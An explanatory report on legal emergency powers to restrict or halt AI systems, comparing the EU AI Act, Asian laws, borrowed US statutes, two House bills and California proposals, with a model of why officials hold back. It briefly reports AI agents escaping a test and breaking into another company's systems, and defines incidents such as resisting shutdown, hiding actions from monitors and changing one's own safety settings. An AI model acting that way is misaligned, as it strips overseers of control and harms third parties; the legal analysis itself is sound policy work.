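# Use and non-use of emergency intervention powers over AI systems and developers

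## What emergency powers over AI are and what it means not to use them

An emergency intervention power over artificial intelligence is a legal authority to order an AI developer or operator to restrict or stop a system quickly, before ordinary proceedings are complete. Other fields have long had such powers. The US aviation regulator, for example, grounded two models of the Boeing 737 by emergency order in March 2019. Powers over AI are newer, and many exist only as proposals. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A month later, AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where the company's own security team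 and software stopped them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, compares these episodes and observes that neither stop rested on a law written for AI, since the Commerce Department used export-control law and Hugging Face was defending itself.

Emergency powers differ from licensing, which requires a company to get official approval before it builds or sells a system. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes the two by timing, since licensing is meant to prevent an emergency far in advance and emergency powers are for use once one has arrived. Emergency powers also differ from fines and lawsuits, which can take years and leave the system running in the meantime.

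Non-use here means that an authority could lawfully use a power in a given case but does not. Whether that is a failure depends on the case, and the record of what happened often does not show if it was one.

### Where a model can be stopped

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, begins with a training run, in which a data centre full of specialised chips processes an enormous body of text, code and images for weeks or months. During the run, training software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights. These are the billions of numbers that make up the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Further rounds of training shape how the model responds to instructions and handles tools. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can then run a copy.

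Most users never have the model's weights. They type into an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on servers in a data centre. This makes access easy to withdraw. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of how far countries can depend on foreign AI, concludes from the June order that a government can withdraw such a model by administrative order at any time and without notice. A developer that publishes its weights gives up control over access, because other people can run copies on their own machines. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to incident response for AI companies, considers restrictions on these open models largely unenforceable.

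Agents add more places to intervene. An agent is a model with access to tools such as a browser, a file system or a company's accounts, so it can carry out tasks as well as describe them. It needs passwords and other credentials, which someone can revoke. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software firm MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. But Perez notes that many parties control an agent at once (the developer, the cloud company, the business that deploys it), so a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another.

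### The orders, from mildest to most severe

O'Brien and colleagues describe measures that developers can take on their own initiative, from blocking a single user to cutting the power. An authority can order most of these measures. They considered models already on the market, and the list below also covers internal use and training.

1. Restrict users or functions. The developer must block certain users, admit only approved ones, cap the number of requests, filter answers on a dangerous subject or cut the model off from some of its tools. The rest of the service carries on.
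2. Reduce computing. The system keeps running, or the research continues, on fewer chips. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown as well as a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
3. Suspend deployment. A suspension is a temporary order to stop offering, using or training a model. At this step it covers only the offering: customers lose access, while the developer keeps the weights and may go on using the model in-house.
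4. Withdraw or recall. Withdrawal removes the model from the market. A recall also reaches copies already in customers' hands, of which there are few for a model behind an API and far too many for one with published weights.
5. Suspend internal use or training. The developer must stop running the model for its own staff, tests and research, or halt a training run. The order can reach systems that the public has never seen.
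6. Disconnect a facility. An order to stop the computing on which a model trains or runs is a compute suspension, and this is its bluntest form. The operator of a data centre cuts the power or the network connection, and other customers' work in the same building may stop too.

Internal use is listed separately because harm can begin there. The OpenAI agents of July were running inside a test, on an unreleased model. The AI Kill Switch Act, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, covers systems that companies offer to third parties and incidents that occur outside structured testing. California officials have proposed more oversight of companies' internal work. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California recommended a state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without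 human input. The report behind that announcement would require developers to disclose the computing they devote to automated research and would let the state restrict it if the risk were catastrophic, according to *California Moves to Wrest the AI Stop Button from the Companies*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

The list ranks measures roughly by how much of a developer's activity they stop, though a measure that looks mild on paper may prove severe in practice, as the nationality rule of June did. The ranking does not reflect the harm to everyone else. Halting a training run mostly delays the developer, whereas the sudden loss of a widely used model can break products that other firms have built on it, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could lead to deaths. Perez finds the same difficulty in chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it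 was meant to prevent, so the law requires operators to stop in a safe sequence. The Californian proposal addresses this problem by requiring officials to choose the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat and to lift the order once the danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

How severe an order is also doesn't show whether it would work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) judges it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centres, and much harder to shut down one that has spread to personal computers. Even disconnecting a large facility might do little to stop a system that has spread this way.

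### Orders, threats, requests and a company's own pause

A compulsory order is legally binding, and a company that disobeys it risks a penalty. A threat is a statement or hint that an order will follow unless the company acts. A request has no legal force, though the office making it may have other ways to put pressure on the company. A company can also pause a model on its own, without any official being involved. Any of these can take the same model offline equally fast, and newspapers may report any of them as a government shutdown or as corporate responsibility, depending on their source.

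Pauses of the last kind are not rare. O'Brien and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after 16 hours because of its abusive output, and Galactica, a model for scientific writing that Meta pulled after three days because it invented facts. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many customers have built into their products, particularly if a less careful competitor is ready to take those customers.

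In practice, it is hard to tell a request from a threat. Perez reports that in June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI complied under protest, but there was no order, and the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements. However, Anthropic had just received an order. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI whom Rozenshtein cites, that order came after Anthropic refused a request to fix a fault or pull the model. A firm that has seen a competitor refuse a request and lose its product may reasonably take the next request as a threat. We can't tell from the wording of the request whether OpenAI took it that way. *Sovereign by necessity?* mentions reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems, and it is similarly unclear whether they agreed freely.

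Some proposals make an emergency order depend on what the company does first. The Californian shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Al Bayan also includes companies that are unable to act, and describes a complete shutdown as the last resort. If such a scheme worked perfectly, there would be hardly any orders, because companies would contain the systems themselves.

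### False alarms and missed emergencies

An authority can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an intervention against a system that would have done no serious harm. A missed emergency is serious harm that an available intervention would have prevented or reduced.

Perez illustrates both with the stop button on an escalator, which is about the simplest emergency power because anyone may use it and it requires no expertise. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Passengers went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. But people can also press the button without cause, and a sudden halt can throw riders off their feet. Making the button easier to use reduces the risk that nobody stops the escalator in an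 emergency, but increases the risk of needless stops.

The acceptable proportion of false alarms depends on the stakes. Suppose that stopping a certain model would do society 1 unit of harm, that the model might do 100 units, and that a stop would prevent all of the model's harm. Ordering a stop is then justified whenever the probability of that harm exceeds 1 per cent. If an authority acted at that threshold, 99 in 100 of its orders would be false alarms, and it would still be right to make them. If the stop would do 50 units of harm, because hospitals and banks relied on the model, the authority ought to wait until harm from the model was more likely than not. A high proportion of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that an authority is reckless, just as a missed emergency does not by itself show that officials were negligent given the evidence they had.

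The two errors also leave different evidence. Harm that nobody prevented is visible, but after an order the harm does not occur whether or not the order was necessary, so the company can always say that nothing would have happened without it.

Political misuse differs from a false alarm because it depends on the official's motive, not on whether the system was dangerous. An official who issues an order to punish a company the government dislikes may happen to stop a dangerous system, and one who acts in good faith may stop a harmless one. Showing misuse therefore requires different evidence, such as whether rivals with equally dangerous models received the same treatment.

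### Three readings of non-use

An episode counts as non-use only if the authority had a power it could have used. Perez divides the conditions for a stop into four: whether interruption is technically possible, who has the authority to order it, what evidence suffices, and whose knowledge counts. The evidence condition concerns the trigger, which is the finding or event that the law requires before an official may, or must, act. Without the trigger, there was no power to use. Lawmakers have left much of this open. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would pull the trigger of an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Until this is clear, outsiders will struggle to tell an official who declined to act from one who had no power to act.

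Where an authority had the power to intervene but issued no order, the company may have repaired the fault or taken the model down because it expected one. Dated messages from the authority would support this explanation if the company's change followed them and matched what officials had asked for. Company documents that gave the expected order as the reason would be stronger evidence. Timing alone is weak evidence because the company may have been about to act anyway, as Microsoft and Meta did without the threat of an order. If firms the authority had no power over corrected the same fault just as fast, the threat probably had little effect.

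Officials may also leave a power unused because they examined the evidence and concluded that the danger was too small to justify it, or that ordering a stop would do more damage than it prevented. Evidence for this explanation would include an assessment written at the time, based on the information then available, and similar decisions in similar cases. Later events are only limited evidence of whether the decision was sound. If each case carries a 10 per cent risk of harm, about nine in ten decisions not to act will look wise in retrospect, including those made without examining the evidence.

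The remaining possibility is that the conditions for using the power were met, but officials avoided using it for reasons that had little to do with the danger. Signs of this would be a staff recommendation that superiors shelved, repeated requests for more data with no date for a decision, or notes that focus on risks to the authority itself and hardly mention the AI system. Avoidance is hardest to detect when it leaves no such records, because an authority that never asks a developer for its test results will never make the finding that obliges it to act. In that case, the evidence is inspections that did not take place and reports that nobody opened.

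Avoidance is narrower than forbearance, which is any choice by an authority not to use a power when the conditions for using it are met. Forbearance also includes relying on a well-founded threat. A successful threat and avoidance can occur in the same episode. For example, an official who dreads a court case may send a warning letter instead of an order, and the letter may work. The difference lies in what the official would have done if the company had ignored the letter. A draft order in the file would be good evidence that the official would have issued one.

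The number of emergency orders a regulator has issued cannot show why it did or didn't use its powers. Three regulators might each have issued no orders in five years for different reasons. The first warned ten companies about dangerous systems, and all ten complied. The second encountered no dangerous systems. The third encountered ten and did nothing, and nine of them happened to cause no harm. A high count is no easier to interpret, since it might result from vigilance, false alarms, or companies that had stopped taking warnings seriously.

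Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained there was no stop. Much of that share reflects a lack of authority or means rather than a decision not to use a power. Among incidents where a stop had been possible, cases of informational, economic or social harm, such as deepfakes and fraud, mostly lacked the legal authority to order one, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical capacity. A collection of harms also leaves out most cases in which a warning worked, because the harm never occurred. A fair measure of non-use would have to start from cases in which an authority knew of a danger and held a suitable power, and most of those are in files that the public does not see.

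## What the laws and bills say an authority may order

The scope of an emergency power depends on five details of the law: who makes the decision, what that person must find first, what the order can stop, how long it lasts, and whether the official "may" or "must" act. An official who "may" order a suspension can lawfully decline, but one who "must" order it (drafters usually write "shall") breaches a duty by failing to act after making the required finding.

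### The European Union's AI Act

Among the AI laws in force that Perez examined, only the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets a public authority take a general-purpose model off the market. Such models can do many kinds of task, and include the models behind chatbots. The power belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose AI Office supervises these models. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office can, in increasing order of severity, demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its provider to change or withdraw it. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

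The office normally starts by using Article 91 to demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other compliance records. If these don't show whether the provider is meeting its obligations, the European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly an EU-wide danger from the most capable models. The article gives an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists as a typical reason to do this, but the office can start without one. The Commission may appoint outside experts and may request access to the model through an API, or to its source code. The request must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. Before making it, the office may hold a "structured dialogue"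 with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

*Article 93* allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition. Read literally, the article requires less evidence for requesting a model's withdrawal than for requesting a better safeguard. A court might well reject that reading, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a provider would argue that withdrawal without an evaluation is neither necessary nor appropriate. Still, the wording leaves the Commission room to act in an emergency before an evaluation is complete.

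The Commission may, but again need not, hold another structured dialogue at this stage. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law. A case that ends this way produces enforceable commitments but no record of a withdrawal.

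The word "request" also understates the consequences of refusing. Perez explains that under Article 101, a provider that fails to comply with a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion. But the model may stay online after the provider refuses, while the Commission prepares the fine.

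Article 93 sets no deadline for the Commission to act, no time limit on a restriction and no procedure for lifting one. Its withdrawal clause concerns the market, so it doesn't cover a training run or a model that a developer uses only in-house.

The Commission can choose whether to act on a frontier model, but national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, must act on dangerous high-risk systems. High-risk systems are AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. If an authority finds under Article 79 that such a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system. Under Article 82, the authority must also require the operator to remove the risk when a high-risk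 system complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

These mandatory provisions have had little to apply to so far. Christoph described the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, while it was still under negotiation. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 in the proposed version, but leaves the August 2026 date for general-purpose models unchanged.

Article 14 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button that lets the people overseeing them halt them in a safe state, but Perez points out that no public authority may press it. Article 26 obliges the organisation using such a system to suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

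### Seven binding provisions in forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments, including statutes, executive orders, international agreements, technical standards and company safety frameworks. He looked for legally binding provisions that let a public authority order a halt, oblige a private party to carry one out, or require developers to build in the capacity to halt. He found them in seven: the EU AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean statutes, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

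How rare such provisions seem depends on how one counts. The 40 in the figure of seven in 40 include 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, which have much the same content and which Perez lists in a single row of his table. Several others are company policies or voluntary standards, which have little if any binding force. Counting each row once gives seven in 28, and counting only the rows for national and regional instruments gives seven in 16. Perez also left out laws that regulate an older activity in which AI is now used, such as vehicle codes, and he doesn't claim to have covered every jurisdiction.

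The seven provisions are more seriously limited in what they can stop. Only three of the instruments provide a way to halt an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, where private parties control the halt, and the Korean and Vietnamese laws discussed below. The remaining provisions mostly suspend a service or end somebody's right to use a system. The Californian provision is the narrowest. For example, if a business that has licensed an image generator alters it so that its output no longer carries the required label of origin, the provider must revoke that business's licence within 96 hours, but the generator keeps running for everyone else.

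**Korea.** Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which dates from 2020, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent services from outside. The head of any central government agency may request a developer, provider or user to activate it if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. As in the EU, "request" understates the effect, because the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The article names no lead agency and sets no time limit, and the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt the shutdown function. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no organisation behind it, could handle an actual emergency.

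Korea's newer AI statute, in force since January 2026, does little to fill the gap. It lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. Its only reference to the older shutdown power, created six years earlier, is a clause that funds research into how to implement it.

**Vietnam.** Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national scheme in his survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible agency may also require a suspension or recall itself "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the authority may order such a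 system suspended if it determines that the system risks causing serious harm, even if nothing has happened yet, whereas the general rule requires it to wait for a serious incident.

**China.** Under the Chinese regulations, regulators act in response to violations, most of which concern content. The 2023 measures on generative AI have them first warn a provider or order corrections. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, "an order is to be given" to suspend the service, according to an unofficial translation, wording that is closer to "must" than to "may". The 2026 measures on AI services that imitate human companions set out similar escalating steps for regulators. They also require providers to limit or stop a service if they discover a major security threat, even without an order.

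Public authorities can thus order some kind of halt under six of the seven instruments, all but California's. Officials must first find a violation in China and under Korea's newer law, a serious incident in Vietnam, and a danger under Korea's older law and most of the EU provisions. They cannot use a power that depends on a violation against a new hazard that no rule yet prohibits, and if they must wait for an incident, they will act too late for whoever is harmed in the first one.

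### What US officials can use now

The United States has no federal statute on stopping AI systems. President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on advanced AI in June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. The executive order directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement with developers that could give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. According to Perez, it doesn't identify anyone who may halt a model, and it states that the section on early access does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Its firmest provision directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the President and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, recommends controls and audits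 but does not mention halting a system.

The states have focused on collecting information from developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Neither law lets the official who receives the report interrupt the model's operation.

Officials who want to stop a model therefore have to use a power created for another field. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum by the Institute for Law & AI, reviewed such powers to see whether the government could track and license frontier models without new legislation, and its short answer was no. Emergency intervention is a more modest aim, because it requires only a power that can be used quickly against one company, and some of the laws in the memorandum provide one.

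Export control, which the Commerce Department used for its June order to Anthropic, is the most usable of them. The department administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern goods, software and data with both civilian and military uses. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The department keeps a list of more than 3,000 controlled items. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for a particular activity.

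Export control has large gaps as a stop power. The rules behind is-informed letters concern weapons, military intelligence and certain chips, so they fit a model that could help to build a biological weapon better than one that has escaped its developer's control. They restrict who may receive a technology and which activities Americans may support abroad, so they would be hard to apply to a dangerous training run in an American data centre staffed by Americans. The regulations also generally do not apply to software that its maker has published without restriction, which excludes most openly published weights.

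The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Institute for Law & AI counts the statute among the more promising ones for oversight. Because of these foreign requirements, it could plausibly be used against, for example, a hostile government renting American computing power, but it is poorly suited to an American company whose model has gone wrong at home.

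The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the President direct industry in the interests of national defence, a term Congress has since defined broadly. President Biden used its information-gathering section in 2023 to make developers report on the training and testing of their most powerful models. Another part lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities". According to the memorandum, the government could in theory reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met its conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. The memorandum describes this use as unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and even during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the Act only to increase production, never to prevent it. The 2019 reauthorisation ran only to September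 2025, so any later use depends on Congress extending the Act again.

The same Act has a less coercive provision that may suit AI better. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between competing companies in the interests of national defence, and gives companies that act under them a defence against antitrust claims. The memorandum suggests that developers could use this to agree on a pause or a maximum pace for larger training runs. Such an agreement couldn't replace an order against a company that refused to join.

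Congress didn't design any of these statutes for dangerous AI models. They don't specify what technical evidence would justify stopping a model or what a developer would have to fix to get the restriction lifted, so officials would have to improvise on both points.

### The proposals compared

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would create a dedicated emergency power: *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose section 8 covers emergency orders, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Governor of California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 would create one at state level. The entries for California combine his release with press accounts of the report behind it.

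| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security | Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials |
| What they must find | An imminent catastrophic risk (a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order) | That a "covered incident" has occurred | That a company refuses, or is unable, to contain a system that has gone wrong; for limits on automated research, a catastrophic risk |
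| What they can stop | Development, deployment or internal use, in whole or in part | Running of the model, user access or the whole system; training is not on the list | The dangerous system, with complete shutdown as a last resort; computing for automated AI research |
| How long | Provisional order up to 45 days; final order up to 90 days, renewable | No time limit | Until the danger has passed |
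| "May" or "must" | May issue an order; must lift it when the risk ends | May issue an order; no duty to lift it | Must choose the least restrictive sufficient measure and lift it when the danger has passed |
| Status | Bill introduced on 23 July 2026 | Bill introduced on 23 July 2026 | Recommendations, not law |

### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

The power would cover any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must either give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, or carry out a cyberattack or an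 act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Fatal medical advice from a model would not qualify, however many people died. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present for months before any harm is near. A Secretary of Commerce could therefore argue that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen presents such a risk on the day it is released. The developer would reply that "imminent" must mean more than that, or Congress would have left it out. A court would have to settle the point, and the scope of the power depends heavily on the answer.

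The Secretary could issue an order in two stages. The first is a provisional order, which the Secretary may issue on a preliminary determination, before making a formal finding or completing a technical assessment. The developer must first receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary determines in writing that the danger is too imminent to allow it. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It can be as narrow as barring certain users or requiring a particular safeguard, or it can stop all work on the model. By default it extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs.

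The developer then has 10 days to apply for a hearing before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary appoints. The Secretary bears the burden of proof and must decide within 30 days of the application. The provisional order lapses 45 days after service or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first.

These deadlines leave the Secretary little time. If the developer applies on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, the order lapses on day 45, which leaves five days to replace it with a final one. If the developer applies on day 1 and the Secretary decides on day 20, the order lapses on day 27. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. A Secretary who missed the date would therefore have to let the developer resume, even if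 the danger was unchanged.

A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, but "only on a fresh finding" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), which must be based on current facts. Without renewal, an intervention could last at most 135 days. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary may choose whether to stop a model, but must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has gone. If a developer asks for an order to be lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

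The bill would also require the largest developers (those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years) to employ an independent verification organisation, a licensed private assessor with access to their records. An assessor that concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours for "consideration" of an emergency order. No provision obliges the Secretary to issue one, but the referral would create a dated record that the Secretary had been told of the danger.

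Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the provisional order lapsed first, a developer might lose 45 days of business without a judge ever considering whether the order was lawful under the statute. The federal district court in Washington would review final orders and could set aside any that were arbitrary or unlawful. A final order would stay in force during review unless the court suspended it. The Secretary would have to notify Congress of every order within three days but would have to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, so the public might not learn of a provisional order while it was in force.

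Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. Wilful violation would be a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison.

### How an AI Kill Switch Act order would work

The AI Kill Switch Act requires that a covered incident has already occurred, though the incident need not have harmed anyone. A covered incident is one of four events outside structured testing: interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down; conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage; concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or a loss of control. Loss of control includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read broadly, this could cover many small malfunctions, such as an agent changing its own safety settings to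 finish a task. The Act could also cover the medical-advice model that falls outside the FRONTIER Act, if that model caused at least 10 deaths.

Under the bill's text, an order depends on a finding that an incident has occurred, so a model that had done nothing yet could not be subject to one, however alarming its test results. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the power more broadly, as one to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The exception for structured testing may be hard to apply. The bill defines red-teaming, the deliberate search for a system's faults, as taking place in a controlled environment. When agents break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, one can argue either that the incident is exempt because it began inside the test or that the exemption ended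 when they left it.

The bill covers companies that offer others AI systems costing more than $100 million in computing to develop, and that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That is a long time for an emergency power triggered by such an incident, although the Secretary of Homeland Security could act sooner on information from other sources.

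Any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It may include the actions that companies must be able to perform, and halting a training run isn't among them. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary might argue that an order can include other actions. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance by audit or inspection, a step that section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lacks.

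The order has no end date, and the bill contains no test for lifting it. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, and disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day. If the Secretary took no further action, the model would stay offline indefinitely, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would go back online after 45 or 90 days.

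### Status and overlap

Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act had become law when Perez completed his study in early October 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' record of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9917, and the legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. Members introduced both bills on the same day, but Perez counts only the AI Kill Switch Act among proposals in Congress.

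California's recommendations would need a statute to take effect. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the Governor vetoed it that September. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. The British proposal for emergency powers over data centres is so far only an amendment.

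The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would partly conflict if Congress passed both as they stand. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8 of that Act. Another statute could authorise such a restriction only if it referred expressly to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. Homeland Security could still act on an incident for other reasons, but a developer would challenge any order based in substantial part on catastrophic risk.

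The same clause would limit the borrowed powers. A Commerce Secretary who believed that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk could no longer use export control to stop it on that ground, and would have to make the findings and meet the deadlines of section 8. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign military, could probably still use export law. Whether export law remained available would therefore depend largely on the reason the official gave. The directive to Anthropic was never published, so the public cannot check its wording on this point.

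The clause binds only federal officials. A separate section of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. That section doesn't mention emergency orders, so a California shutdown power might survive it. But California might be unable to require the disclosures and incident reports its officials would use to decide when to order a shutdown.

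## Why an official with the power might not use it

The two US bills and the EU's power over general-purpose models all leave officials free not to act. Whether they act will depend on how dangerous the model is and on how each outcome would affect the officials themselves. Economists and political scientists have studied such choices for decades, mostly among elected politicians and regulators of electricity and medicines. Writing the decision as arithmetic makes their theories easier to compare.

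### Two thresholds

Start with an official who cares only about the public interest. Let p be the probability that a model causes a disaster if nobody intervenes, H the harm the disaster would do, e the share of that harm a suspension would avert, and S the cost of the suspension to everyone who uses the model or earns money from it. The official should act when

p · e · H > S

Suppose the disaster would do $100 billion of harm, and a suspension would avert 80 per cent of that harm and cost $2 billion. The official should then act if the probability of the disaster, p, is above 2.5 per cent ($2 billion divided by $80 billion).

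Now take an official who cares only about blame. Let M be the blame for a missed emergency, a the chance that anyone traces the failure to this official, F the blame for a suspension that never proves necessary, and v the chance that later evidence vindicates the suspension. Doing nothing carries an expected blame of p · a · M. A suspension removes the share e of that, but exposes the official to F unless vindication comes. The official therefore acts when

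p · e · a · M > (1 − v) · F

If a missed emergency brings five times as much blame as an unvindicated suspension and has an even chance of being traced to the official, and a suspension has a 20 per cent chance of being vindicated, the official is safer ordering one only when the probability of an emergency is above 40 per cent. Between 2.5 and 40 per cent, the public would want a suspension and the official would not order one. At 20 per cent, for instance, a suspension would avert $16 billion of expected harm at a cost of $2 billion, but the official would still be safer doing nothing.

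After a scandal, the same official may start to overuse the power. Suppose the last disaster ended several careers, so that a missed emergency now brings 50 times the blame of a needless suspension, and somebody will certainly trace it to the official. The official's threshold for intervening then falls to 2 per cent, slightly below the public one.

All these numbers are illustrative. The table shows how far the official's threshold moves when they change, with e at 0.8 throughout.

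| Situation | M ÷ F | a | v | The official acts when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Good evidence on file | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Responsibility spread over many agencies | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100%, so never |
| After a scandal | 50 | 1 | 0.2 | 2% |

The cost of the suspension, S, doesn't appear in the official's inequality. It matters to this official only if the people who bear it complain, which would raise F. If a suspension cost $20 billion, the public threshold would rise to 25 per cent, but the official who fears a repeat of the scandal would still act at 2 per cent. At a probability of 10 per cent, that official would impose $20 billion in costs on other people to avert $8 billion of expected harm.

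The same inequality covers political misuse. An official whose superiors dislike a company may expect praise for suspending its model. That would make F negative, so the official would gain by acting even if p were zero.

Most officials care about both the public and themselves, so their threshold in ordinary times will fall between the two, at 2.5 to 40 per cent. The formula also treats the chance of vindication as fixed, although a suspension is more likely to be vindicated if the danger was real. But if only suspensions of dangerous models can be vindicated, and half of them are, the upper threshold in ordinary times is still 40 per cent.

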